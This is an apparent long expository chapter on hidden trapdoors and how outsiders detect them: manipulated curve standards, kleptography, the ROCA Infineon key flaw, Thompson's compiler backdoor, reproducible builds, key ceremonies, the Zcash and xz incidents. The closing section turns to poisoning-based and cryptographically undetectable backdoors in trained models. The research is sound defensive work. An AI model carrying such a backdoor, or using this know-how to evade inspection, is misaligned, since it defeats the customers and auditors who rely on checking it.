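If Juniper had derived its Q from a published phrase, anyone could have recomputed the point and noticed that the one in the 2012 software didn't match. Designers have long tried to avoid suspicion this way by taking constants from familiar mathematics, such as sines in the hash function MD5 or cube roots of small primes in SHA-2. They call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers." For elliptic curves, they may instead publish a seed, hash it to obtain the curve, and call the result *verifiably random*.

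What anyone can verify is the step from seed to curve. The designer may have tried many seeds and published the one that suited them. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, measured how much freedom of this kind remains, in a satirical paper written as advice to a saboteur. They supposed that the saboteur secretly knows how to break a small fraction ε of the curves that the public considers safe. If the public would accept any of N curves, the chance that at least one of them is breakable is

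1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With a million acceptable curves and a weakness that affects one in a million, that comes to about 63%.

A designer who starts from a natural constant still has to choose which constant to use, how to write it in binary, which hash function to apply, and what to do when a candidate curve fails a safety test. The team used existing procedures to model what the public would accept. Plausible variations on the procedure behind the Brainpool curves, a European set, gave more than a million curves, even though the team allowed only 17 familiar constants and their reciprocals. Variations on a Microsoft procedure gave hundreds of thousands. To show that the search was practical, the team produced respectable-looking curves, named BADA55, with rare properties chosen in advance and unrelated to security.

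They did not show that anyone had manipulated a real standard, or that a secret class of weak curves exists. Their argument also does not apply to every kind of constant. Choosing among a million recipes would not have helped the NSA plant a trapdoor in Dual_EC, because each recipe would have given a Q with an unknown d, and finding d for any one of a million such points is no easier than finding it for a single point. A public recipe would therefore have prevented the trapdoor, but would have left the designer some freedom to choose a weak curve. A designer can reduce that freedom by committing to the whole recipe before computing anything, or by drawing the randomness from several parties who are unlikely to collude.

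### Which subversions testing can catch

After the Snowden disclosures, cryptographers returned to Young and Yung's problem and asked what a user could prove about software from an untrusted supplier. In *Cliptography*, Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) considered an opponent who supplies every program, including the one that generates keys. A tester runs these programs and compares them with the public specification. The researchers wanted a design for which any such opponent either gets caught or gains no useful advantage.

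Testing is effective against a program that should always give the same answer to the same input, provided that the tester knows what inputs it will receive in use. If the program deviates on a fraction δ of those inputs, t random tests expose it with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^t.

If a program is wrong 1% of the time, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching an error. If it is wrong on only one input in 2⁶⁴, no feasible number of tests is likely to find the error, although ordinary users are just as unlikely to encounter it. The error becomes dangerous when an opponent knows that input and can supply it.

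Programs that make random choices are harder to check because the tester has no single correct answer to compare with. Russell and colleagues cite earlier proofs that such a program can leak secrets to its author while its output remains indistinguishable from that of a program without the leak. Comparing a program with its specification also only catches departures from the specification, so it would not have flagged products that used Dual_EC with NIST's points, as the specification allowed.

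Their solution is to change the specification so that users hash the values supplied by the key generation program before using them. For Dual_EC, users would hash the supplied Q to get a new point, whose d the supplier could not feasibly know. The team proved that such designs can give secure digital signatures and a random number generator without a trapdoor, even when the opponent wrote all the programs. The proofs treat the hash function as an ideal random function, a common simplification that no real hash function fully satisfies. Encryption took longer, because earlier schemes still depended on some trusted component or on limits to what the opponent could do. In 2017 Russell, Tang and colleagues reduced that dependence in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary* by dividing the software into separate modules and checking them against one another.

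## ROCA and the certified chips, 2012 to 2017

Many ordinary faults in a generator leave signs in its output, though a trapdoor like Dual_EC's does not. In 2012 two teams looked for such faults by collecting and comparing millions of public keys.

### Surveys of public keys

In *Public Keys* (2012), Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues examined 11.7 million keys from existing public collections. The RSA keys among them contained 6.4 million distinct values of N. Of these, 12,934 shared a prime with at least one other, which let the team factor all 12,934. One prime appeared in 4,627 different keys. Another group of keys used only nine primes, and each of the 36 possible pairs appeared as a key. A generator that can produce only nine primes would give this result.

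An earlier analysis had found the standards for generating RSA keys satisfactory. Lenstra and colleagues did not dispute this for a key considered alone, but the analysis did not cover whether two owners might generate the same prime.

In a survey published the same year, Heninger and colleagues traced weak keys to the devices that made them. They multiplied all 11 million of their values of N together and compared each one with the product of the rest, which took 1.3 hours on a rented computer and cost about $5. Comparing the values pair by pair would have taken 30 years. Nearly all the weak keys came from routers, firewalls and similar devices, which make a key automatically when they first start and may not yet have collected much unpredictable data. If two devices start in the same state and diverge only after choosing p, they will share that prime. The team found vulnerable products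 from 55 manufacturers.

Repeated keys were weaker evidence of a fault than shared primes. About 61% of the web servers in the scan shared a key with another server, often because a hosting company had put one key on many machines. The team counted only 5.6% of the scanned servers as vulnerable.

Certified hardware had similar problems. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) studied keys from Taiwan's citizen identity cards, some of which had a faulty random number generator. By comparing keys to find shared primes, the researchers recovered 103 private keys. The shared primes had visible patterns, and searching for other primes with similar patterns brought the total to 184.

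### Tracing a key to its maker

Even a sound key can reveal which program made it. In *The Million-Key Question*, Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016) generated more than 60 million key pairs using 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcards, which are plastic cards with chips that can make and store keys. They could read the open-source libraries' code, but card makers keep their code confidential.

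OpenSSL, for example, rejects any prime p for which p − 1 is divisible by 3, so its primes leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and the product of two such primes leaves 1. For instance, 5 × 11 = 55 leaves 1. Other libraries also accept primes like 7, and 5 × 7 = 35 leaves 2. A public key that leaves 2 therefore can't have come from the tested version of OpenSSL.

The team combined several clues of this kind and sorted the 38 sources into 13 groups. On average, their classifier picked the right group 40% of the time from one key and 85% from ten keys with the same origin. They suggested using it to check whether a company that promises to keep keys in secure hardware does so.

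When Švenda's team divided the primes from one card, the Infineon JTOP 80K, by small primes, the remainders were not distributed as they should have been. The card's random number generator also failed some standard statistical tests, but this was a separate fault. When the team joined the card's primes into a stream of bits, leaving out a few bits at each end, the stream passed the same tests. The team concluded that the keys it had studied generally contained enough randomness to withstand known factoring attacks. At the end of January 2017, several of the same researchers discovered that Infineon's keys did not contain enough randomness to withstand them.

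### How Infineon's chips built their primes

Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), worked out the structure from the keys alone. Every prime from Infineon's library had the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first several primes, and only k and a vary between keys of the same length. For a 512-bit key, M is the product of the 39 primes from 2 to 167. It is 219 bits long, while p is only 256 bits long, which leaves little room for chance. The choice of k contributes 37 bits and the choice of a contributes 62, so the library could produce about 2⁹⁹ different values of p, out of roughly 2²⁵⁶ numbers of that length.

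The likely reason for this design was speed. To find a prime, a program usually tests large random numbers until one passes. Most candidates fail because a small prime divides them, and each test takes noticeable time on a smartcard. A number of the form above can't share any of M's prime factors, so the chip wastes fewer tests.

Nemec's team noticed that Infineon's method resembles one for smartcards that Joye and Paillier had already published. Joye and Paillier's method draws a random number where Infineon's library always uses 65537, and it loses only about half a bit of randomness.

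### The fingerprint in the public key

A smaller M shows how the flaw appears in the public key. Let M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, so the powers of 65537 leave the same remainders as the powers of 17:

17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173, 1,

after which the list repeats. It has 12 entries, whereas numbers that share no factor with 210 can leave any of 48 remainders (the *invertible* remainders).

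With k = 1, the formula can give the primes 210 + 17 = 227 and 210 + 83 = 293. Their product is N = 66,511. Dividing N by 210 leaves a remainder of 151, which is on the list. The product of two such primes always leaves a remainder on the list, because multiplying two powers of 17 gives another power of 17. If the second prime is instead 223, which the formula cannot produce, N is 50,621 and the remainder is 11, which is not on the list.

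With M = 210, an unrelated key passes this test one time in four. Including 11 and 13 in M raises the number of invertible remainders to 5,760, but the powers of 65537 still reach only 12 of them, so an unrelated key passes one time in 480. With the 39 primes the library used for 512-bit keys, the powers reach about 2⁶² of 2²¹⁶ remainders. The chance of an accidental pass is then 2⁻¹⁵⁴, and smaller for longer keys. Nemec and colleagues tried the test on three million keys from the library and one million from OpenSSL, and it classified every key correctly.

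The tester checks whether some power of 65537 leaves the same remainder as N when divided by M. This is a discrete logarithm problem, the kind that keeps Dual_EC's trapdoor hidden. Here it takes microseconds to solve because M is a product of small primes, so the tester can solve it in small pieces and combine the answers.

A cruder sign could be found with school arithmetic. Dividing any power of 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, so every public key from the library does the same. Ten keys unrelated to the library would all do so about once in ten million tries. Dividing by 3, 5 or 7 on its own gives no such clue, because the powers of 65537 leave every possible non-zero remainder.

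The structure also made it practical to compute the private key from the public key, without access to the chip. In the worst case, a 1,024-bit key took 97 days on one processor core, or about $76 of rented computing. For a 2,048-bit key, the team estimated a worst case of 141 years, or about $40,000, and an average of half that. Anyone with a thousand cores could divide the work among them. The library changed M with key length, so a 2,048-bit key was easier to factor than a 1,280-bit one. Factoring a 4,096-bit key was impractical. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, another team had used summary details of the first attack to produce a more successful one by early November 2017.

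### Where the weak keys were

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and announced it publicly on 16 October. Between those dates, they ran the fingerprint test on every collection of keys they could get. They called the flaw ROCA, after the title of their paper.

| Source of the keys | Examined | With the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 (55%) |
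| Estonian e-resident cards | 4,414 people | 4,414 (100%) |
| Estonian mobile identities | 30,471 people | 0 |
| Laptops with a trusted platform module | 41 models | 10 (24%) |
| PGP keys for email and signatures | about 9 million | 2,892 |
| Login keys of GitHub developers | 4.7 million | 447 |
| Web certificates | over 100 million | 15 distinct keys |
| Bank payment cards | 13 cards | 0 |

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security chip in a computer that stores keys and records which software the machine has started. Many of the PGP keys probably came from the YubiKey 4, a small security device that plugs into a computer. Weak PGP keys became more common from July 2015, which the paper links to the device's launch, and 436 of them carried text that identified it. About a third of the weak PGP keys and just over half of the weak GitHub keys were short enough to factor. The factorable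 GitHub keys included some that gave access to popular software projects.

The paper estimates that at least tens of millions of devices contained the flaw, but this is largely extrapolation. Estonia's figures are so good because it let outsiders look up citizens' public keys, which few countries did. For Slovakia, the team had only two identity cards, both weak, and could not tell whether they came from one bad batch or represented the whole country. The samples of 41 laptops and 13 payment cards are also too small to reveal much about the market.

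In September 2017 the Estonian government warned that 750,000 digital identities were vulnerable, according to TechBeacon's *ROCA encryption #fail*. Estonians use the cards to sign documents, file taxes and vote online. At an average of $20,000 per key, attacking all the cards would have cost about $15 billion. But an attacker could afford to forge one chosen person's signature, and the cost per key might fall. In early November the government suspended the certificates on the affected cards until holders updated their cards. The updated cards used elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA keys, and Nemec's team had found no fault in how the chips generated elliptic-curve keys.

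Many chips store the library in memory that cannot be rewritten after manufacture, so their owners had to replace the card or import a key made elsewhere. Infineon issued an update for its TPMs, but keys that a chip had already made stayed weak until they were replaced.

### What the certificates covered

The affected products held certificates under two schemes. FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory examines a product against its *security target*, a document stating what the product should do and which threats it should resist. The laboratory's effort determines the product's *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7.

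Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first certified one of Infineon's chips together with its RSA library in September 2012, at a level just above EAL6, according to the certificate database sec-certs. It renewed the certificate in November 2015 after the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated the product, reusing some of the 2012 results. The product name on the certificate includes version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, which Nemec's team identified as the probable source of the weak primes.

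The evaluators probably saw the source code. The certification report, BSI (2015), lists the requirements the product met. One of them, ADV_IMP.2, requires the manufacturer to give evaluators the implementation of all its security functions. Another, AVA_VAN.5, requires the scheme's most demanding search for vulnerabilities. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon provided the library only in compiled form, even for certification. Their statement is hard to reconcile with ADV_IMP.2, and may describe what Infineon's customers received.

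In *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Infineon says that the foundations of the algorithm, which it calls Fast Prime, date from 2000 and that the algorithm was first used around ten years later, after "thorough reviews". Infineon also says that the BSI certified the function as part of the library and that nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. The document does not describe what the reviewers tested.

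The security company RSA gave two reasons why certification could miss the flaw in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017). A certificate covers only what is in the evaluation's scope, and it shows that the manufacturer implemented a function securely, not that the function is secure in every way. The first reason fails if Infineon is right that the BSI certified Fast Prime. The second is more convincing, because a laboratory could confirm that a chip runs Fast Prime exactly as designed, and that it resists probing and deliberate faults, without asking whether Fast Prime is a good way to choose primes.

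An evaluator who did ask could have used the formula to count the possible primes. There were 2⁹⁹, far too many to try one by one, so the evaluator might have considered that enough. Someone also had to realise that the structure helped with factoring, and the method that Nemec's team adapted for this was published in 1996. The evaluators could have run an easier check by generating a few thousand keys and looking at their remainders when divided by small primes.

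The desire for speed explains the Infineon card's constructed primes better than the certification rules do. US standards require, for some key lengths, that p − 1 and p + 1 each have a large prime factor. Random primes do not guarantee this, so the rules may have encouraged constructed primes, but Švenda's team found no such guarantee in the card's primes either.

Nemec and colleagues also criticise the scheme for rewarding secrecy, since a product scores better if its implementation is hard for attackers to obtain. They argue that secrecy delayed the discovery of the flaw and so increased the number of weak chips in use. This is plausible, because a cryptographer who read the formula might have been suspicious at once. But publishing the code would not have ensured an early discovery, as Debian's faulty line was public for 20 months before anyone reported it.

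BSI's 2015 report acknowledged some of these limits. It warned that attack methods evolve, recommended regular reassessment, and disclaimed any endorsement or warranty. After ROCA, a new certificate, BSI (2018), listed version 2.07.003 of the RSA library as an alternative to version 1.02.013. The old version may have stayed on the certificate because its other functions, such as encryption and signing, were sound.

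### True statements about weak keys

Some security chips can sign a statement that they generated a particular key themselves, a process called *hardware key attestation*. The chip signs with another key that traces back to its manufacturer, and a bank or employer checks the signature before trusting the new key. The check excludes keys made on an ordinary computer, where malicious software might have copied them.

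If an affected chip signed such a statement about an RSA key from Fast Prime, the statement was true, and it showed that the faulty generator had made the key. A key made with OpenSSL on a laptop and then copied into the chip would have been safe from ROCA but could not have had the statement. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, recommended making keys outside the device so that owners could keep a backup, and owners who did so happened to avoid the flaw.

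Each TPM has a permanent *endorsement key* that identifies it as genuine. Infineon says it made these keys in the factory with a slower algorithm, so the flaw did not affect them. But a TPM makes other keys itself, including those it uses to sign reports of which software the computer has started. Someone who factored one of those keys could forge a report with a signature that looked genuine, and so hide malicious software. That risk would also matter for any scheme that uses keys held in chips to attest AI training.

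A key that passed the fingerprint test had almost certainly been made with Infineon's construction, but not necessarily on an Infineon chip. The 15 web keys, most of which seemed to belong to industrial control systems, passed the test, but most of the 15 began with values the team had never seen in keys from the smartcards and TPMs it studied. The researchers suspect that another program built primes in the same way.

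### Finding the flaw from outside

Nemec and colleagues discovered ROCA from the keys alone, which is about the best result that inspecting finished artifacts can achieve, but they had several advantages. They could buy the cards and export private keys as well as public ones. Collecting a million key pairs from one card took two or three weeks, and the team could compare them with keys from dozens of other sources. The fault also affected every RSA key the library generated, so they did not have to find a rare failure.

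Even so, the flaw remained for more than four years after the first certificate, and the team recorded the odd remainders in its 2016 study without recognising the danger. Their test for single keys also detects only keys made with this construction. Cards from five other manufacturers passed it, but the researchers caution that a related method could produce weak keys without the same fingerprint.

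Inspecting keys in bulk has continued to reveal faults of this kind. According to a summary of *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys* on thenote.app, researchers searched a collection of real keys and found many with a telltale pattern. They traced one group to CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program that combined random numbers of one size with storage blocks of another. Its makers released an update that checks for affected keys and prompts users to replace them.

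In 2024 another flaw became known in BSI-certified products, including some with Infineon chips. heise online's *EUCLEAK* describes it as a side-channel vulnerability, meaning that an attacker learns a secret from physical effects of the computation, such as its timing or the radiation it gives off. The attacker can recover the secret key a device signs with and then forge signatures without the device. The BSI had to recertify some products, which met the security criteria only with updated software. The keys were sound, so no survey of public keys could have found the flaw, and someone had to measure a chip while it was signing.

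## Witnessed key generation and reproducible builds, 1984 to 2026

Nobody could tell from Dual_EC's constants who held the trapdoor, and laboratories certified Infineon's chips without noticing the pattern in their keys. Programmers and cryptographers have also tried letting outsiders check production itself. They recompile programs and compare the results, generate keys in front of witnesses, and sign a record of each step. These methods can show that a maker followed a stated procedure but not that the procedure was sound, and the flaws in Debian's OpenSSL, Dual_EC and Infineon's chips (ROCA) were all in the procedure.

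### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, the file of instructions that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so they need an existing compiler to produce each new version.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering the C compiler for the Unix operating system. When the altered compiler compiled Unix's login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password known to Thompson. When it compiled its own source code, it produced another altered compiler. Thompson could therefore delete the alteration from the source, and anyone who recompiled the clean source with it would still get an altered compiler.

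A careful reader could have found Debian's faulty line in its public source code, but the source of Thompson's compiler would have shown no trace of its backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He had taken the idea for the backdoor from Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system.

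### Wheeler's second compiler

An auditor could in principle read the executable itself, but Wheeler (2009) says in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that this is impractical for a large compiler. His alternative develops a suggestion that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. It needs a second compiler, T, which the auditor has good reason to think does not contain the same alteration.

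Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a compiler executable A matches its published source, s_A. The auditor also needs s_P, the source of the compiler that supposedly produced A, which is often an older version of the same program. The auditor uses T to compile s_P, then uses the resulting compiler to compile s_A. If c(s, X) stands for the file that compiler X produces from source s, the final result is

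c(s_A, c(s_P, T)).

The auditor compares this file with A, bit by bit.

The two should be identical even though T and the original compiler translate programs differently. The file that T produces from s_P will differ from A's real parent, but both come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output from s_A. Similarly, two programs built by different compilers will both print 4 when they calculate 2 + 2. If A contains an alteration like Thompson's and T does not, the two files being compared will differ. Recompiling A with its own parent would not reveal the alteration, because a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself exactly.

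Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The largest was GCC, which compiles much of the world's free software. For that test he used Intel's compiler as T. At first the files did not match. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling everything, contrary to its documentation. After he corrected the process, the files matched exactly. A mismatch therefore shows only that one of the assumptions is false, and the auditor must find out which.

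T can contain faults, or even malicious code, as long as they don't affect this particular compilation. The compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input. Another of Wheeler's test compilers, tcc, did not meet this condition because it used uninitialised values, the kind of data that had led to the Debian affair. Even after a match, reviewers still have to check the source.

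### Rebuilding a package

Most users of free software install executables that somebody else compiled. The source is public, but users cannot easily tell whether the executable came from it. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit.

When Debian builds a package, its build machine writes a file describing the environment, including the versions of the compiler and other tools. A *rebuilder*, which may be a volunteer's computer, reads this file, installs the same versions, compiles the same source and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. If the two match, a tampered build machine could have added something to the package only if the rebuilder's machine added the same thing.

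Rebuilding a program from source and comparing the result with the distributed copy can detect an intruder who changes the program during compilation. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders changed the company's network-management software this way, and SolarWinds signed and distributed the result. A rebuild from the company's source would have differed, but customers could not do one because the source was private. Had Juniper's customers been able to rebuild ScreenOS, they would have noticed the replaced constant only if the intruder had left the original in the source. A rebuild would not detect Thompson's compiler, because the rebuilder uses the same compiler as the distributor.

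Honest builds often differ too. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) lists embedded times, unpredictable compiler behaviour and file system differences among the causes. If a program stores the time it was compiled, for instance, two builds a second apart will have different hashes. Developers usually fix this by taking the date from the source package instead of the clock. Others have had to remove the name of the build directory.

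Others worked on reproducible builds before Debian did. In the 1990s Cygnus, a company that supported free software, made several GNU tools reproducible, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). The developers of Bitcoin Core did the same for their software in 2011, because a tampered copy could have stolen users' money. The Tor Browser's developers followed in 2013.

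### Debian in 2026

In May 2026 Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that software would now keep a package out of "testing", the staging area for the next release, if it was new and rebuilders could not reproduce it, or if it had been reproducible before and no longer was. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) invited maintainers to request exceptions.

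Levsen's figures from that month cover Debian for ordinary 64-bit PCs. Rebuilders had matched 97.2% of packages in forky, the next release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current one. They had matched only 82.7% of trixie's security updates, though this was a small collection in which 15 source packages had failed.

Debian also runs a stress test that builds each package twice, deliberately varying conditions such as the date. The Reproducible Builds project reports on an undated page that 95.4% of forky's packages passed. A package that fails can still be reproducible when the rebuilder copies Debian's conditions. Gevers considers reproducibility under those conditions more relevant to users because it concerns the files they install.

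*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users benefit only if someone rebuilds the software and the users' own computers act on the result. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asked his audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a tool that could spread that trust by intercepting each package before installation and requiring signed confirmation from a chosen number of independent rebuilders. The published version is a demonstration, and it refuses a package if any of its dependencies has not been reproduced.

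Other collections of software are much further behind. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 12,180 popular releases of packages for Python, the usual language for working with AI. Two automated tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The team then wrote a program that ignores differences its rules class as harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. This is a useful gain, but users must now trust those rules. Wheeler had warned that showing a difference is harmless can be extremely difficult when an adversary may have chosen it.

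Old packages can also become impossible to rebuild. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the distributor F-Droid had previously reproduced (summarised in Reproducible Builds 2026, July report). They built 83%, and 94% of those matched, which is about 78% overall. Most failures came from missing components. An auditor who arrives years later therefore needs the old tools and libraries as well as the record that lists them.

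### Key ceremonies

Rebuilding does not work for cryptographic keys, because a key that an outsider could reproduce would be useless. Organisations instead invite people to watch the most important keys being generated.

The best-known example is the root key of the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as debian.org into numerical addresses. Signatures protect these translations from forgery, and the chain of signatures ends at the root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the private key at secure sites in California and Virginia. The key stays inside *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant devices that generate keys and sign with them.

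ICANN's staff normally hold a ceremony every three months to use the key, and they rarely generate a new one. They follow a published script and record the time of each step and any departure from it. Volunteers from the internet community hold the credentials that unlock the devices, and at least three of a site's seven must take part. ICANN broadcasts each ceremony and publishes the records, and outside auditors examine its controls. The ceremony computer starts from a disc whose hash the participants compare with the one in the script. Outsiders can rebuild the disc's contents from source and check that they get the same hash.

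The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, sets similar rules for the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. Before generating a root key, an authority must write a script for the process. A qualified auditor must watch the process, or the authority must record all of it on video. The auditor then gives a written opinion on whether the authority followed its script and used suitable controls to keep the key secret and intact.

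Such a ceremony makes it hard for one employee to copy a key or quietly use a different device. But witnesses can't see the random numbers inside the device, and they shouldn't, because the key must stay secret. If a device had used Infineon's Fast Prime method, everyone could have followed the script and the auditor could have written a favourable report about a key with the ROCA pattern. A ceremony in 2007 that used the faulty OpenSSL on a Debian computer could also have produced a flawed key and a favourable report, even in a locked room with no network connection. Testing the new public key for known patterns would help, but neither pattern was known in 2007.

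### Zcash's shared secret

Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, needed a ceremony to create the public parameters for its original proof system. Its users can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment and still show that the payment is valid by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. The parameters were computed from secret numbers, and anyone who knew those numbers could have forged proofs and created money. As with Dual_EC, nobody could tell from the parameters whether someone had kept the trapdoor.

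Zcash's developers had six participants build the parameters together, so that none of them ever knew the whole secret. A simplified version uses the same small curve as the Dual_EC example, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, and starts from the point G = (5, 1). The first participant picks the secret number 2 and publishes 2G = (6, 3). The second picks 3, multiplies the published point by it and gets (16, 13). The third picks 4 and gets (9, 16), which becomes the parameter. The combined secret is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. (It has the same effect as 5, because multiples on this curve repeat after 19.)

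If the first two participants conspire, they know that their numbers multiply to 6, but they still need the third number, which links (16, 13) to (9, 16). In this example they could try all 18 possibilities, but on a curve of realistic size they would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible. If the third participant destroys that number, nobody can recover the combined secret. The same holds whichever participant is honest, so one honest participant is enough to protect the secret.

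The real parameters included a long list of such values, and each participant had to prove that they had computed their share correctly. The participants recorded the public results on DVDs and then destroyed the computers they had used, according to Sophos' *zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019). A user needed to trust only one of the six participants to have been honest and to have kept intruders out of the computer.

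On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered a flaw in the published method for computing the parameters. The method produced extra values that the system did not need. Anyone with these values could make a proof of one transaction pass as a proof of another, and so create any amount of Zcash. The values were in the ceremony's public transcript, so a counterfeiter would not have needed any participant's secret.

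The transcript was meant to let outsiders check the participants' work. Checking it would have shown that they had followed the method correctly, because the method itself called for the extra values. Finding the mistake required examining the mathematical argument for the method's security. More participants would not have helped, since an honest one would have computed the same extra values.

SiliconANGLE (2019) reports that only four people knew of the flaw until an upgrade removed it on 28 October 2018. The company said that until then, an attacker could have counterfeited the currency undetected. It said it believed nobody had, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm because Zcash hides transaction amounts to protect its users.

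### Signing each step

A ceremony with witnesses is too slow for software that changes every day. Developers can instead have the people and machines involved sign a record of what they did. Three projects supply different parts of such a system.

In *in-toto*, which researchers at New York University helped create, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the production steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record with the hashes of the files they received and produced. If the source code's hash at review differs from its hash at compilation, somebody changed the code in between. The check can miss tampering if the plan omits a step or allows the wrong person to change a file.

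*Sigstore* makes software signing easier. Developers often lose signing keys, and users may not know which keys to trust. With Sigstore, a developer logs in through an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, built from hashes so that observers can detect if anyone removes or changes an entry. A developer can watch the log for signatures made with a stolen account. The log identifies the account that signed a file, but a dishonest developer can still produce valid signatures.

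*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence about how a program was built. At build level 1, the maker provides a record of the build. At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. At level 3, the service also keeps builds separate from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so that a developer who controls those instructions can't forge the record. An early draft had a fourth level that asked for reproducibility unless the maker could justify its absence. Version 1.0 dropped that level in 2023, so *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* is out of date where it lists verified reproducible builds among the requirements of the highest level.

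A signed record can cover a program that nobody can rebuild exactly. *Kettle* (2026), a proposal for signed builds, notes that many production builds do not give the same output every time, and that a single such component breaks the guarantee of reproducibility for the whole. But users must trust whoever signed the record. Bastin and Galowicz, whose work the June report of Reproducible Builds also summarises, argue that matching results from independent machines protect better against tampering than a record of origin alone. In the same report, Muto and Suzaki object that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing, and propose a signed record of the files that the build actually read.

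Each argument is right about one threat. An independent rebuild will catch a build machine that falsely reported what it did, while a detailed record may show that a machine that reported accurately used the wrong compiler. Neither would have caught the Debian bug, because Debian's machines compiled the intended source with the intended tools. Developers now keep the same kinds of records for AI models, which are usually much harder to rebuild exactly.

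### The xz release files

An attack on xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, shows why it matters where a record begins. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor. He had been investigating slow remote logins and errors from Valgrind, the tool whose warnings had led Debian to change OpenSSL. Someone using the name Jia Tan had made the releases, after contributing to xz for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers.

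Programmers keep their source code in a *repository*, which records every change. The xz project's repository was public, but Debian and other distributors built their packages from separate release archives that the maintainer prepared and uploaded. Some of the malicious material was in the repository, but a part that the backdoor needed was only in the archives.

Signatures did not help, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Sigstore would only have confirmed, correctly, that the archives came from the maintainer's account. Rebuilding Debian's package would not have helped either, because its source included the altered archive. A rebuilder would have started from the same files and could have produced an identical result.

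An in-toto plan could have exposed the difference if it had required the release archive to match the repository, apart from files generated by a trusted machine, but not if it had let the maintainer assemble the archive by hand. SLSA's level 3 could also have exposed it, because a hosted service would have built the archive from the repository and signed a record of doing so. A handmade archive would have had no such record, but distributors would have had to require one, and in 2024 most free software did not supply it.

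Even a complete record would have shown only that the archive matched the repository, and it would still have been accurate if the repository had contained all of the malicious material. The public could then have reviewed all of that material, which is a real improvement, but the part that was in the repository had attracted no suspicion for about a month. SLSA has since added levels for source code, and the highest requires a second person to approve each change. A project like xz, with very few active maintainers, may have difficulty finding a second person.

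Comparing archives with repositories after the event is also laborious, because the two often differ for innocent reasons. *VCAligner*, a paper by Li, Jiang and colleagues in the project's July report, examined 2,984 Python packages. The usual method uses version labels to find the point in a repository's history that a release came from. It seemed to work for 85% of the packages, but the rest would have left auditors with more than 10.3 million recorded changes to check. Matching the contents of files instead cut the total to under 65,000. The xz archive also contained many harmless files that standard tools had generated and the repository lacked, so an auditor who compared the two would still have had to recognise the malicious one.

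## Proofs about hidden defects in trained models, 2017 to 2026

Someone who knew where to look could read the xz backdoor in its files, but a trained neural network has only weights, which cannot be read like code. Starting with a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu and two colleagues, experiments showed that a company hired to train a model could return one with a backdoor, often by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) traces how *triggers*, the inputs that set off the hidden behaviour, developed from a single fixed word into sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns. Other researchers built detectors, and attackers found ways around them. Neither side could settle whether a backdoor could be made undetectable, partly because nobody had precisely defined what that meant.

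### A definition of undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues took a definition from cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered a customer who pays a provider to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank orders a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but a dishonest provider might hold a secret key that shows how to change any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

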